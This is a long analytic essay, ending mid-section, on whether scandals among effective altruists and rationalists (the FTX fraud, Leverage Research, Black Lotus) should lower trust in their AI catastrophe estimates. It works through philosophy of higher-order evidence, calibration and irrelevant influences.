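# Misconduct in effective altruist and rationalist circles as evidence about the reliability of AI risk estimates

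## The argument from misconduct to doubt about AI risk estimates

Since 2022, critics have argued that scandals among effective altruists and rationalists give outsiders a reason to doubt those communities' estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The two communities overlap, and both did much to raise the alarm about AI. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the argument in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been financing the Future Fund, which made grants for work on existential risk, meaning threats that could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its future. In *A simple point about existential risk*, published on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as they could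 be. He was therefore sceptical that they could predict existential risk in general, which involves far more complex and distant systems.

### The communities and their estimates

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. It started small, with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it now steers tens of billions of dollars in grants and lists existential risk from AI among its top concerns. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss how to reason well and correct their own biases. Its central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them into AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems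 act in accordance with human values. Most academics avoided the field until quite recently. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that they dismissed it as "very fringe".

In a talk at St Andrews a month after his post, Cowen called it an interesting question "historically, sociologically" why the fear of AI had become intertwined with work against malaria (quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023)). The two strands are now hard to separate. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study how the overlapping groups recruit, forecast and publish, and contend that the groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In this argument, "the community" means these overlapping networks and the AI risk organisations they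 founded or funded. Its boundaries are unclear. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

The community also pays for much of the field. Its biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as that outlet discloses. Money has begun to arrive from elsewhere. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026.

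An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by a given date. The Future Fund published one about seven weeks before FTX went bankrupt, when it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its mind. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, estimated that if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential through loss of control of AGI. By AGI he meant, roughly, computer programs that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

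The condition makes a large difference. Beckstead gave 20% to AGI by 2043 and 60% to AGI by 2100, with about twice as much probability on the early years as on the last ones. He stated no figure for 2070, but if the yearly probability declines in a straight line, those numbers imply a little over 40%. His overall probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and then ruins humanity's prospects is therefore about 6%. Scott Alexander, probably the most widely read rationalist blogger, gave a flat 33% for existential risk from AI in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The community has no single estimate, so a critic has to say which estimate the misconduct discredits.

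Cowen's complaint best fits Beckstead's estimate, because Beckstead also ran the Future Fund, whose staff failed to see the danger. But it fits only loosely, since Beckstead described the figures as his own and not necessarily the team's, and he relied heavily on reports from Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation, and on an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. After the Future Fund dissolved, Open Philanthropy ran its own smaller contest, with $225,000 in prizes, which asked for the same conditional probability.

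### Evidence about a reasoner

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Beckstead explained his credences as betting odds he considered fair. At 15%, he would be about equally happy to buy or sell, for $15, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so the odds only express how confident he was. He said he had no detailed model with strong empirical support for them.

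A medical case helps show how a bankruptcy could bear on an estimate of AI risk. A doctor examines a patient with stomach pain and says she is 90% sure he has appendicitis. The patient knows no medicine, so he becomes 90% sure too. This is deference, which means adopting another person's credence because it is theirs, without assessing the reasons oneself. If a scan then shows a healthy appendix, the patient has first-order evidence, which bears directly on the claim. If a nurse instead mentions that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours, he has higher-order evidence, which is about how well someone has reasoned. It bears on whether he has appendicitis only through what it suggests about the doctor's reasoning.

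The example of the sleepless doctor comes from Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), though in his version the nurse tells the doctor himself about his lack of sleep, and he lowers his confidence in his diagnosis until he has rechecked it. Christensen adds that such evidence can matter to one person and not to another who has all the same information. A colleague who has slept well and read the patient's results herself can disregard the nurse's remark, but the patient can't, because he has only the doctor's word. Readers of AI risk estimates range from those who, like the colleague, can assess the evidence themselves to those who, like the patient, must rely on someone else's judgment.

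The doctor's tiredness also doesn't show whether his estimate was too high or too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, drawing on the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo, notes that higher-order evidence typically bears on a belief regardless of its content. If the exhausted doctor had put the chance of appendicitis at 2% and sent the patient home, the nurse's remark would have given him reason to worry more.

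First-order evidence about AI risk includes arguments about whether advanced systems would seek power, experiments on existing systems, and the pace at which capabilities improve. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses such evidence to argue that people overestimate existential risks, for example in Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*. The main scandals are the fraud at FTX, killings that prosecutors have linked to a breakaway rationalist group known as the Zizians, accounts of psychological abuse at the research organisation Leverage, and complaints that effective altruist organisations mishandled reports of sexual misconduct. None of these events bears directly on whether a future AI system would escape human control, so if they are evidence about AI at all, they are higher-order evidence.

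### The five premises

Cowen left most of the steps unspoken. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The community failed in certain ways.
2. The failures reveal a fault of reasoning.
3. The same fault also affected the community's AI risk estimates.
4. The reader's credence depends on those estimates.
5. Correcting for the fault lowers that credence.

These five premises together imply that a reader who learns of the failures should think an AI catastrophe less likely than before. A reader who rejects any one of them can accept the other four and keep their earlier estimate.

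The failures are hard to deny, but people can dispute whose they were. Cowen wrote about people associated with one fund, and speaking of "the community" adds thousands who never met Bankman-Fried. But he was not a marginal figure. Van der Merwe and Stafforini, who edit a newsletter on existential risk, described him as having been one of the largest and most prominent supporters of longtermist causes, which put the long-run future first. It is harder to blame a whole community for the acts of a violent splinter group.

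A defender can also accept that the failures happened but deny that they reveal a fault of reasoning (premise 2). Bankman-Fried deceived people, and people who reason well from a liar's claims can still reach false conclusions. Dishonesty is also not an error of reasoning, since someone who steals may still forecast well. A critic therefore has to identify a specific fault, such as overconfidence, too much trust in a few leaders, or a habit of ignoring outsiders, and explain why the failures are evidence of that fault rather than of bad luck or bad character.

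Much of the disagreement is about whether the fault also affected the AI estimates (premise 3). Cowen argues that people who miss a nearby danger are unlikely to do better with one that is remote and complicated. Defenders reply that spotting fraud and assessing a technology are different skills. The strength of Cowen's inference probably depends on the fault. Trusting rich donors too much might distort decisions about whose money to take without affecting an analysis of AI systems. Insularity would more easily affect both, and Transformer describes funders and AI safety researchers who live and work so close together that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". A critic with evidence of that sort from the AI work itself can start from premise 3 without citing the scandals.

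In the Future Fund's contest announcement, Beckstead had conceded that entrants might reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that it had been a mistake. As a check, the fund planned to let a second jury, made up of superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting shorter-term events), recommend prizes that the fund's own judges had refused.

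Premise 4 is about the reader. A person who has worked through the case for AI risk has an independent impression, meaning the credence she would hold from her own assessment before giving weight to what others believe. So far as her credence rests on that impression, she is like the rested colleague and can disregard FTX. Few people can claim this without qualification, because members of the community wrote many of the arguments an outsider would read and ran many of the experiments. Even a careful independent assessment may therefore depend on what they chose to write about and test.

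Premise 5 concerns the direction of the correction. A reader who stops trusting the community returns to her fallback estimate, the one she would hold if the community's opinion counted for nothing, which need not be zero. If she now says 20% and her fallback is 5%, she can fall as far as 5%. If her fallback is also 20%, she stays where she is, and if it is 30%, she should become more worried. In Cowen's own example, the people at the Future Fund overlooked a disaster. That is an error of too little alarm, and taken alone it gives no reason to think that they exaggerate dangers elsewhere. A critic who argues from it to a lower credence needs a further reason to think that the community's estimates of AI risk err towards alarm.

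Each of the five premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree. They can vary in how many people were involved in the failures, how strongly the failures indicate a fault, how much the fault distorted the estimates, and how much of the reader's credence rests on those estimates. Doubts about the premises also compound. Suppose a reader finds each premise 80% probable, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. She would think the argument as a whole probably fails, even though she finds each step plausible. The 33% is only the probability that her credence should fall at all, and how far it should fall is a separate question.

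### Low risk and weak grounds

Claiming that AI risk is low is stronger than claiming that one's grounds for thinking it high are worse than they seemed. Philosophers call evidence against a claim itself, such as the clean scan, a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater, in the account of John Pollock that Christensen quotes, attacks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat can also be partial, reducing the support that a justification provides.

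News of the doctor's sleepless night resembles an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the patient's grounds for believing that he has appendicitis without showing that he doesn't. Christensen thinks the resemblance is imperfect, because in an ordinary undercutting case the evidence stops supporting the conclusion, whereas the tired doctor's evidence may support her diagnosis as strongly as ever. She is no longer entitled to rely on her own reading of it. Likewise, the case for AI risk could be sound even if the people who made it have given others good reason to distrust their judgement.

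Cowen's Marginal Revolution post supports only the weaker claim. He thought that many of the real sources of existential risk come down to "hubris and human frailty", and he advised investing in talent and good institutions instead of fine-tuning predictions, but he did not call AI safe. He argued for his doubts about the danger itself elsewhere; Astral Codex Ten quotes him insisting that all the scenarios, including AI risk, are distant possibilities.

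The weaker claim can still lower a credence. A patient who believed he had appendicitis only because the doctor did should now move towards the rate of appendicitis among people with the same pain, even though he has learned nothing new about his appendix. It is less obvious where a reader of AI risk estimates should move, because there are no comparable planets from which to calculate a rate. When the Future Fund invited criticism, Beckstead thought it "really possible" that the whole concern with AI was a "misguided sideshow", and also really possible that the fund should be concentrating on AI even more.

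## Decide whether evidence about a reasoner should change the belief

The patient with the tired doctor has an easy choice because he has only her word to go on. Philosophers disagree about a harder case, in which someone reasons correctly and then learns something that casts doubt on her own reasoning. Someone who has worked through the argument for AI risk and then hears that the people who taught it to her behaved badly may be in that position.

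### A correct answer and a drugged coffee

In the same paper as the doctor example, Christensen imagines volunteering to test a drug that impairs people's performance on simple logic puzzles. About 80% of people are susceptible. They feel normal but almost always get the answers wrong, and he watches videos of them confidently asserting absurdities. Before he takes any pills, the experimenters give him a practice question. If all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull, since if he were, he would be a fierce bull. The experimenters then tell him that they had already put the drug in his coffee.

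Christensen thinks his confidence should now drop dramatically, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune and his reasoning was flawless. He suggests that anyone who doubts this ask whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on the answer. Suppose the puzzle had instead been about the right dose for a critically ill patient. If he should have someone check his answer before writing the prescription, that is because the news about the coffee should have made him less sure.

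Learning that his coffee was drugged doesn't weaken the man's evidence, just as learning about the sleepless night doesn't weaken the doctor's. The facts of the puzzle still entail his answer. By contrast, a juror who learns that the suspect has an identical twin has a weaker case than before. The drugged man must still put his evidence aside, at least to some extent, which Christensen calls bracketing. Christensen admits that bracketing has a drawback, because the man ends up with a credence that fits the facts of the puzzle worse than the one he gave up.

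Without bracketing, the man could argue himself out of any doubt. He could reason that Ferdinand is certainly not a bull, that he gave this answer, that susceptible people get the answer wrong, and that he is therefore probably immune. Christensen imagines the susceptible people in the videos saying the same thing about their own wrong answers. Philosophers block this move with an independence principle, under which a person estimating her reliability on a question may not rely on the reasoning that is in doubt. So a person who learns that her teachers were prone to groupthink can't conclude that they were thinking clearly on the grounds that they accepted the arguments for AI risk and those arguments are sound.

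### Matching credence to reliability

Independence constrains how a reasoner estimates her reliability, but not what she should do with the estimate. Calibrationists think her credence should equal it. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2014) illustrates the view with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that people who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only 50% of the time. A calibrationist says her credence in having enough fuel should now be 50%, however good the calculation was. In a dissertation defending calibrationism, Steel (2015) argues that people should follow the higher-order evidence alone, whatever the first-order evidence supports.

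Applying this to AI risk estimates takes some care. Schoenfield defines a person's judgement as the answer she would think more likely on the first-order evidence alone, so someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% judges that there will be no catastrophe. If a scandal lowers her estimate of her own reliability on the question from 85% to 70%, the formula raises her probability of catastrophe from 15% to 30%. Critics of the community don't want that result. It arises because the formula moves her probability closer to 50% as she becomes less confident in her reliability. That makes sense for a pilot who is either right or wrong about her fuel, but much less sense for a forecaster whose estimate may be too high or too low.

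A better question is how probable a catastrophe is, given that someone with this person's weaknesses arrived at 15%. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, compares two general models of higher-order evidence and prefers one that takes roughly this approach. He accepts that people who follow it will fairly often hold a credence they think their own evidence doesn't support. To apply it to AI risk, a critic needs some idea of which way people with those weaknesses tend to err.

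### Three objections

Thomas Kelly thinks views of this kind discard too much evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If they average their credences, both end up at 50%. Kelly objects that their opinions cancel out but the evidence remains, so it should pull both below 50%. On his Total Evidence View, evidence about the reasoner counts alongside all the other evidence. As Schoenfield notes, Kelly could therefore allow the pilot to become less confident without dropping all the way to 50%.

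Christensen replied that the two people don't have quite the same evidence once they have shared their opinions, because each can use the other's opinion, but not his own, to check his reasoning. The one who misread the evidence then has both the evidence and a colleague's dissent against him, so he has more reason to change his estimate. This reply preserves the idea that good reasoning should count for something, but neither it nor Kelly's view helps either person find out whether he is the one who misread the evidence. The man at 80% also believes that the evidence supports him, and if he gives extra weight to the evidence as he reads it, his estimate will stay too high.

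Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* makes a more radical objection. She points out that two plausible rules conflict in the drug case: believe what the evidence supports, and suspend judgement when there is strong reason to think one's reasoning is flawed. Philosophers could try to combine them into a single rule that covers every situation, but a person can also get evidence that she has misapplied that rule, and then the same conflict arises. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person who holds it has strong evidence that it isn't. On her view, the pilot's belief may remain rational if the pilot's sums were right. One can still criticise the pilot for flying on, because habitually ignoring hypoxia warnings is likely to be fatal.

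Christensen had already discussed a master rule. He thinks someone could write one down, but that it would only hide the conflict. A rule for choosing between keeping a promise and relieving suffering wouldn't show that promises have no value. Similarly, the drugged man loses something whichever response he chooses, though Christensen denies that this leaves the man without a best response. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call rational. A person deciding how worried to be about AI would find Lasonen-Aarnio's answer hard to use, because they would already have to know that their own reasoning was sound.

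Schoenfield's dilemma is about which claim should get the calibrated credence. One option is whatever the person herself concludes. But suppose someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that tails is due. She would then be rational to be confident that tails is due, because the formula depends only on her expected reliability, which is high. The same problem would arise if a forecaster treated her good record on elections as enough reason to believe whatever she concluded about AI.

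The other option is to make one's credence in whatever the first-order evidence really supports equal to one's expected reliability. Schoenfield gives a counterexample. A man judges from weather data that tomorrow will be sunny. A trustworthy oracle tells him that the data support rain and that his judgements from such data are nearly always wrong. His expected reliability is close to zero, so the formula gives him a credence close to zero in rain, even though the data, the oracle's testimony and his record of error all support rain.

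A calibrationist could fall back on the weaker claim that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for rational belief. Schoenfield thinks this leads to strange advice. On the most plausible version of the claim, a pilot who made a mistake in her fuel calculation has no rational credence available. She could then reason that turning back is rational only if she has enough fuel to go on. Schoenfield suggests that we stop treating calibrationism as a principle about which belief states are rational.

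These objections seriously weaken calibrationism as an exact formula. They do less damage to the modest claim that the pilot should become less sure, which Kelly can accept and Lasonen-Aarnio can recommend as a sensible habit. Christensen himself isn't certain of conciliationism, his view that people should become less confident in a belief when equally competent people disagree with them. He told 3:16AM that he was significantly less confident in it than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but that he suspected he was still a bit more confident than the view allows.

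### Believing what one's friends believe

Someone who worries about AI might discover that they do so because of the people they happened to meet. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with an example in which the cause of a belief also justifies it. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Having friends who worry about AI can cause someone to share their belief without justifying it in the same way.

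*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that has influenced a person's belief but does not bear on whether it is true. Its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments, and Cohen found this pattern disturbing.

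Take a programmer who moves to Berkeley for a job, finds a room in a house full of AI safety researchers, and after two years puts the risk at 20%. A college friend took a similar job in Boston, has read the same papers, and says 1%. The programmer is fairly sure she would also say 1% if she had moved to Boston.

White thinks that if such a discovery gives any reason for doubt, it does so by showing that intelligent and informed people would disagree. Vavova answers that disagreement isn't essential. If a dictator brainwashed a whole population, nobody would dissent, but each person would still have reason for doubt on learning what had happened. So if the friend in Boston also said 20%, that would reassure the programmer only if the friend hadn't been exposed to the same influences.

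Every belief has some irrelevant causes, though, and nobody can give up all their beliefs. To separate harmful causes from harmless ones, Vavova describes an experiment in which people watch a short video, then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and find the data compelling. The experimenters later tell them that, for half the subjects, the video contained hidden cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way. A subject now has about a 50% chance of having misread the data, and she can't dismiss this by remembering how good the data were. An experimenter could conceivably have been primed too, but she has no evidence that she was, so she needn't worry.

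Vavova holds that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it, where being mistaken includes being overconfident or unreliable as well as holding a false belief. She rejects the stricter principle that they must revise whenever they lack good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. People can't show, independently of everything they believe, that they aren't brains in vats, so the stricter principle would require them to doubt nearly everything.

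How much the programmer should revise her belief depends largely on what she thought of her friends in the two cities before AI came up. If she considered them equally thoughtful about technology, the gap between 20% and 1% shows that something is misleading one of the groups, and she has no independent reason to assume it is the Boston group. She should therefore move her estimate toward theirs. If she knows that nobody in Boston has spent more than an afternoon on the subject, she can keep more of her confidence. She has less reason for confidence if she has grounds to suspect what Vavova calls a guru effect, in which people adopt the opinions of a charismatic leader.

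Misconduct can count as evidence against a belief about AI here. An account of people in the programmer's circle submitting to a charismatic leader against their better judgement passes the independence test because it is unrelated to the arguments about AI. It also makes a guru effect in that circle more likely. The Future Fund's misjudgement of Bankman-Fried passes the test too, but it gives the programmer reason to think she is mistaken only if her belief about AI came from a similar kind of trust.

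Killings by members of a splinter group seem to bear on her even less. *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others* discusses "unwelcome epistemic company", which arises when someone finds that people with unreliable beliefs or abhorrent values agree with her. An unreliable person's agreement is often no evidence either way. If he formed his opinion by tossing a coin, his agreement should not change her confidence. It should worry her if he is wrong more often than he would be by chance, or if they both got the belief from the same source in the same way.

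Critics of the community often complain instead that nobody has shown that its members can forecast human extinction. This complaint points to a lack of reasons to think the members are right, and Vavova's principle doesn't require anyone to revise a belief on that basis. Her argument doesn't fully answer the critics, though. One can ask for a track record in a field where mistakes take decades to come to light without asking for one everywhere, so the demand doesn't lead to general scepticism. But the friend in Boston has no record of forecasting extinction either, so the demand gives the programmer a reason to treat her 20% as tentative but not to adopt his 1%.

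Vavova also leaves open how far, and in which direction, a person should revise a belief, since nobody can correct for an influence without knowing what it did. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, adds "gray cases", in which learning about such an influence worries a person but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He thinks the worry still gives the person a practical reason to act on it. The programmer could, for example, spend a weekend reading the best sceptical papers she can find.

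### Whether an argument screens off its source

Most of this dispute matters only to a reader who assessed the arguments herself, and who may feel that she can forget where they came from. A reader who took someone's word, as the patient did, has no reasoning of her own to set aside.

Yudkowsky defended something close to this in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Neither gives reasons, so it is sensible to believe the geologist. He then imagines two people who make surprising claims about physics. If one gives a detailed argument with references and the other relies on leaps of faith, it is sensible to believe the one with the better argument. Yudkowsky thinks authority and argument form a chain rather than two parallel kinds of evidence, because true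 claims tend to have good arguments and good arguments tend to convince experts.

In a chain like this, someone who knows the middle link learns nothing more about the first link from the last one. If rain makes the pavement wet and wet pavement makes people slip, then seeing a man slip is some evidence of rain. It adds nothing for someone who already knows that the pavement is wet. Let T be the truth of a claim, A the argument for it and E the fact that an expert endorses it. Then

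P(T | A, E) = P(T | A)

and a reader who has fully taken in the argument can ignore the endorsement. She can also ignore any news that discredits the endorser. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who knows only that an expert endorses a claim can still learn a lot from the argument.

Yudkowsky concedes that the equation never holds exactly in practice. If it did, FTX would be irrelevant to anyone who had understood the case for AI risk. But a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and it can take decades of experience to judge how strong a step in an argument is. Yudkowsky would give a statement about probability theory slightly more credence if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself. The equation is most accurate for mathematical proofs and for experiments that anyone can rerun, and much of the case for AI risk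 is neither. Beckstead, for example, admitted that he had no well-supported model, so a reader who follows all his reasons may still have to guess how much weight to give them.

The screening also fails if the source chose which arguments the reader would see. Suppose someone reports that a coin came up heads ten times. If those were his first ten tosses, the coin is probably not fair, since a fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in a thousand attempts. If he tossed it twenty times and mentioned only ten of the heads, the result is unremarkable, since a fair coin gives at least ten heads in twenty tosses about 59% of the time. The reader hears the same report either way, so she has to know something about the reporter to interpret it. Similarly, she can correctly judge every argument she has seen for AI risk and still be misled if the community promoted arguments for alarm and neglected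 the replies. Evidence that its members suppress inconvenient doubts would then be directly relevant to her credence. She could reduce the problem by looking for objections from people the community neither pays nor publishes.

The community may also have trained the reader's judgement, which is harder to deal with. Her impression of an argument's strength depends both on the argument and on the habits with which she approaches it. If she learned on LessWrong which considerations matter and which objections are naive, then evidence that the teaching was faulty is also evidence about the reliability of her impression. Rereading the arguments won't tell her whether the teaching has distorted her judgement. The forum post *Beware Superficial Plausibility* describes people who are badly wrong about a well-established matter and whose early arguments nonetheless "sound so reasonable". Such arguments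 could also mislead an outsider, so avoiding the community's training is not complete protection.

### What each reader should do

The following views all support much the same advice for a reader who took the community's word. She should rely on it less, provided that the misconduct really is evidence of unreliability about AI. Steel and Christensen would say so directly. On Kelly's view, she has little to weigh against the bad news, because she has hardly any first-order evidence of her own. Lasonen-Aarnio defends people who responded correctly to their evidence, and the correct response to this reader's evidence is to trust a discredited witness less. She also has what Vavova asks for, a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the arguments about AI.

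The philosophers disagree about what a reader who assessed the arguments herself should do. Steel would have her ask how reliable people with her training are on questions like this and adopt whatever credence the answer indicates, however strong the arguments seem to her. Christensen would also have her set aside her reasoning to some extent, but only if she has reason to distrust her own thinking. Without such a reason, she is like the doctor's rested colleague and can stay confident. Kelly would let her move part of the way, and less far the better the arguments really are. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the reader's credence may still be rational if she read the evidence correctly, though she can't confirm that by consulting her own opinion. Vavova would have her look for a specific reason to think she shares the fault, and keep her credence if she finds none.

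That search may fail if the community shaped nearly everything she knows about the subject. Elga, whom Schoenfield quotes, thinks that questions about one's reliability can lack an answer when the material to set aside is "enmeshed in too much of your reasoning to be cleanly factored off". In 3:16AM, Christensen describes an extreme case, a drug that makes people wildly wrong about everything, including how to avoid the errors it causes. He asks what a rational person should believe on learning that she has taken it, and answers, "It beats me." Few readers are in such a bad position. Most can do what Christensen recommends to engineers, which is to ask a colleague to check the design of a bridge. For the programmer in Berkeley, the colleague should be someone who learned about AI from people outside her community.

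## Work out what each failure shows about how people reasoned

The scandals among effective altruists and rationalists involve both bad conduct and bad judgement, often in different people. A thief may still forecast well, so a critic who wants to draw conclusions about AI risk estimates should focus mainly on the bad judgement. For example, an honest accountant who invests his clients' savings in a friend's company without reading its accounts may be a worse judge of investments than one who embezzles.

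### The fraud at FTX

According to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), FTX's collapse cost customers about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried had assured customers that their money was safe while he moved it to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he also controlled, and spent it on property, political donations and investments. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* recounts that three of his four closest deputies pleaded guilty and testified that he had told them to cover shortfalls at Alameda with customers' deposits.

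A Manhattan jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. Kaplan has refused him a new trial, and the White House has publicly declined to pardon him. He is due for release in 2044.

It is hard to say what the fraud reveals about Bankman-Fried's own reasoning. Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong and had made a very bad bet on his chances of getting caught, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*. The defence wanted to show that his investments were sound and that everyone would have got their money back in time. If he believed that, he was badly overconfident, but the appeals judges didn't have to decide whether he did. They ruled that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their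 money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

In a March 2022 interview, Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing. Each round raises the expected value (the average of the outcomes, weighted by probability) by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. Someone could understand these odds perfectly and still make this choice, which many people find reckless. It shows a willingness to gamble with what belongs to others, which is different from a tendency to get probabilities wrong.

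The people who trusted Bankman-Fried matter more here, because they included Beckstead and others who directed money to AI safety. Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that leading effective altruists had heard warnings about him years earlier. In 2018 senior staff at Alameda confronted him over what they considered reckless management, poor record-keeping and dishonesty, and about half the staff left. According to Alter's sources, people from Alameda took their concerns to Beckstead and to Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. They said some of those who heard the complaints dismissed them as an ordinary quarrel at a start-up.

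Four years later, MacAskill offered to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was considering buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to the long-term future of humanity. The messages became public in Twitter's lawsuit against Musk. MacAskill's answer looks like a halo effect, in which people assume that someone with one good quality, here concern for future generations, also has others, such as honesty.

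Defenders reply that Bankman-Fried fooled nearly everyone. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customer funds that year at about 1%. Professional investors valued the company at $32 billion at its peak, and journalists wrote admiring profiles. The warnings from 2018 were about Alameda, not FTX, which didn't exist until 2019. Former Alameda employees told Alter that they hadn't expected a crime on this scale.

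This is a good defence against the charge that effective altruists were unusually gullible. One default can't prove that a 1% forecast was unreasonable, since about one in a hundred such events should happen. But the comparison with Metaculus makes the leaders look somewhat better than they should, because its forecasters had to rely mostly on public information, whereas MacAskill and Beckstead had reportedly heard from insiders. Someone who has better information than the public but judges no better has probably made poor use of it. Metaculus is also popular among effective altruists, so its forecasters may not have been a separate group.

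Hardly anyone in the movement seems to have discussed whether a major donor might be a fraud, so people may have erred more by never considering the probability than by setting it too low. Anyone who looked up how crypto exchanges usually fare would soon have found Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, which went bankrupt in 2014 after losing its customers' coins. So much of the movement's money came from one young company that even a small chance of disaster was worth a few weeks of someone's time. A defender can fairly answer that charities face many dangers with a 1% probability, can't investigate them all, and didn't know in 2021 which one would matter.

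Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other central organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. At the end of 2023, the charity announced that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. It also agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The lawyers' finding clears the staff and trustees of complicity, but people can also miss a fraud because they dismissed warnings, and the charity published only a summary.

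FTX is moderately good evidence that some leading effective altruists judged Sam Bankman-Fried, a generous ally, too favorably and gave too little weight to people who had fallen out with him. It is weaker evidence about how they reason about technical questions, where nobody is trying to win their trust.

### Groups that lost touch with outsiders

False statements misled Bankman-Fried's supporters, but the members of several small groups around the rationalist community mostly misled themselves and each other. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025) draws on interviews with ten people associated with such groups to explain what went wrong. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and concentrates on three that did harm.

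Leverage Research was an independent organisation whose staff tried, among other projects, to build a complete theory of psychology. They drew diagrams of how a person's mental processes fitted together and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they believed. Someone briefly irritated with their partner could report not loving them and end the relationship. Researchers later came to think that mental processes could spread between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but many gradually came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about demons and magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other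 with occult rituals.

Brennan's account helps explain how intelligent people got there. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly socialised and dated within the group, and often got their therapy, meals and transport from it. Teams kept their work secret even from each other, so the teams that had stayed sensible couldn't act as a check on the others. Leverage also disliked firing people and moved those who fitted badly from team to team. Interviewees who knew the organisation said no single person was to blame. One trainer ran six-hour sessions that broke people down, and the sessions gave her panic attacks that kept her from sleeping.

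Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, and did much of the damage there. He taught that people were selfish and constantly deceived themselves and others. One former member told Brennan that this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. When a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would ask several others what they thought. If three told him he was wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector.

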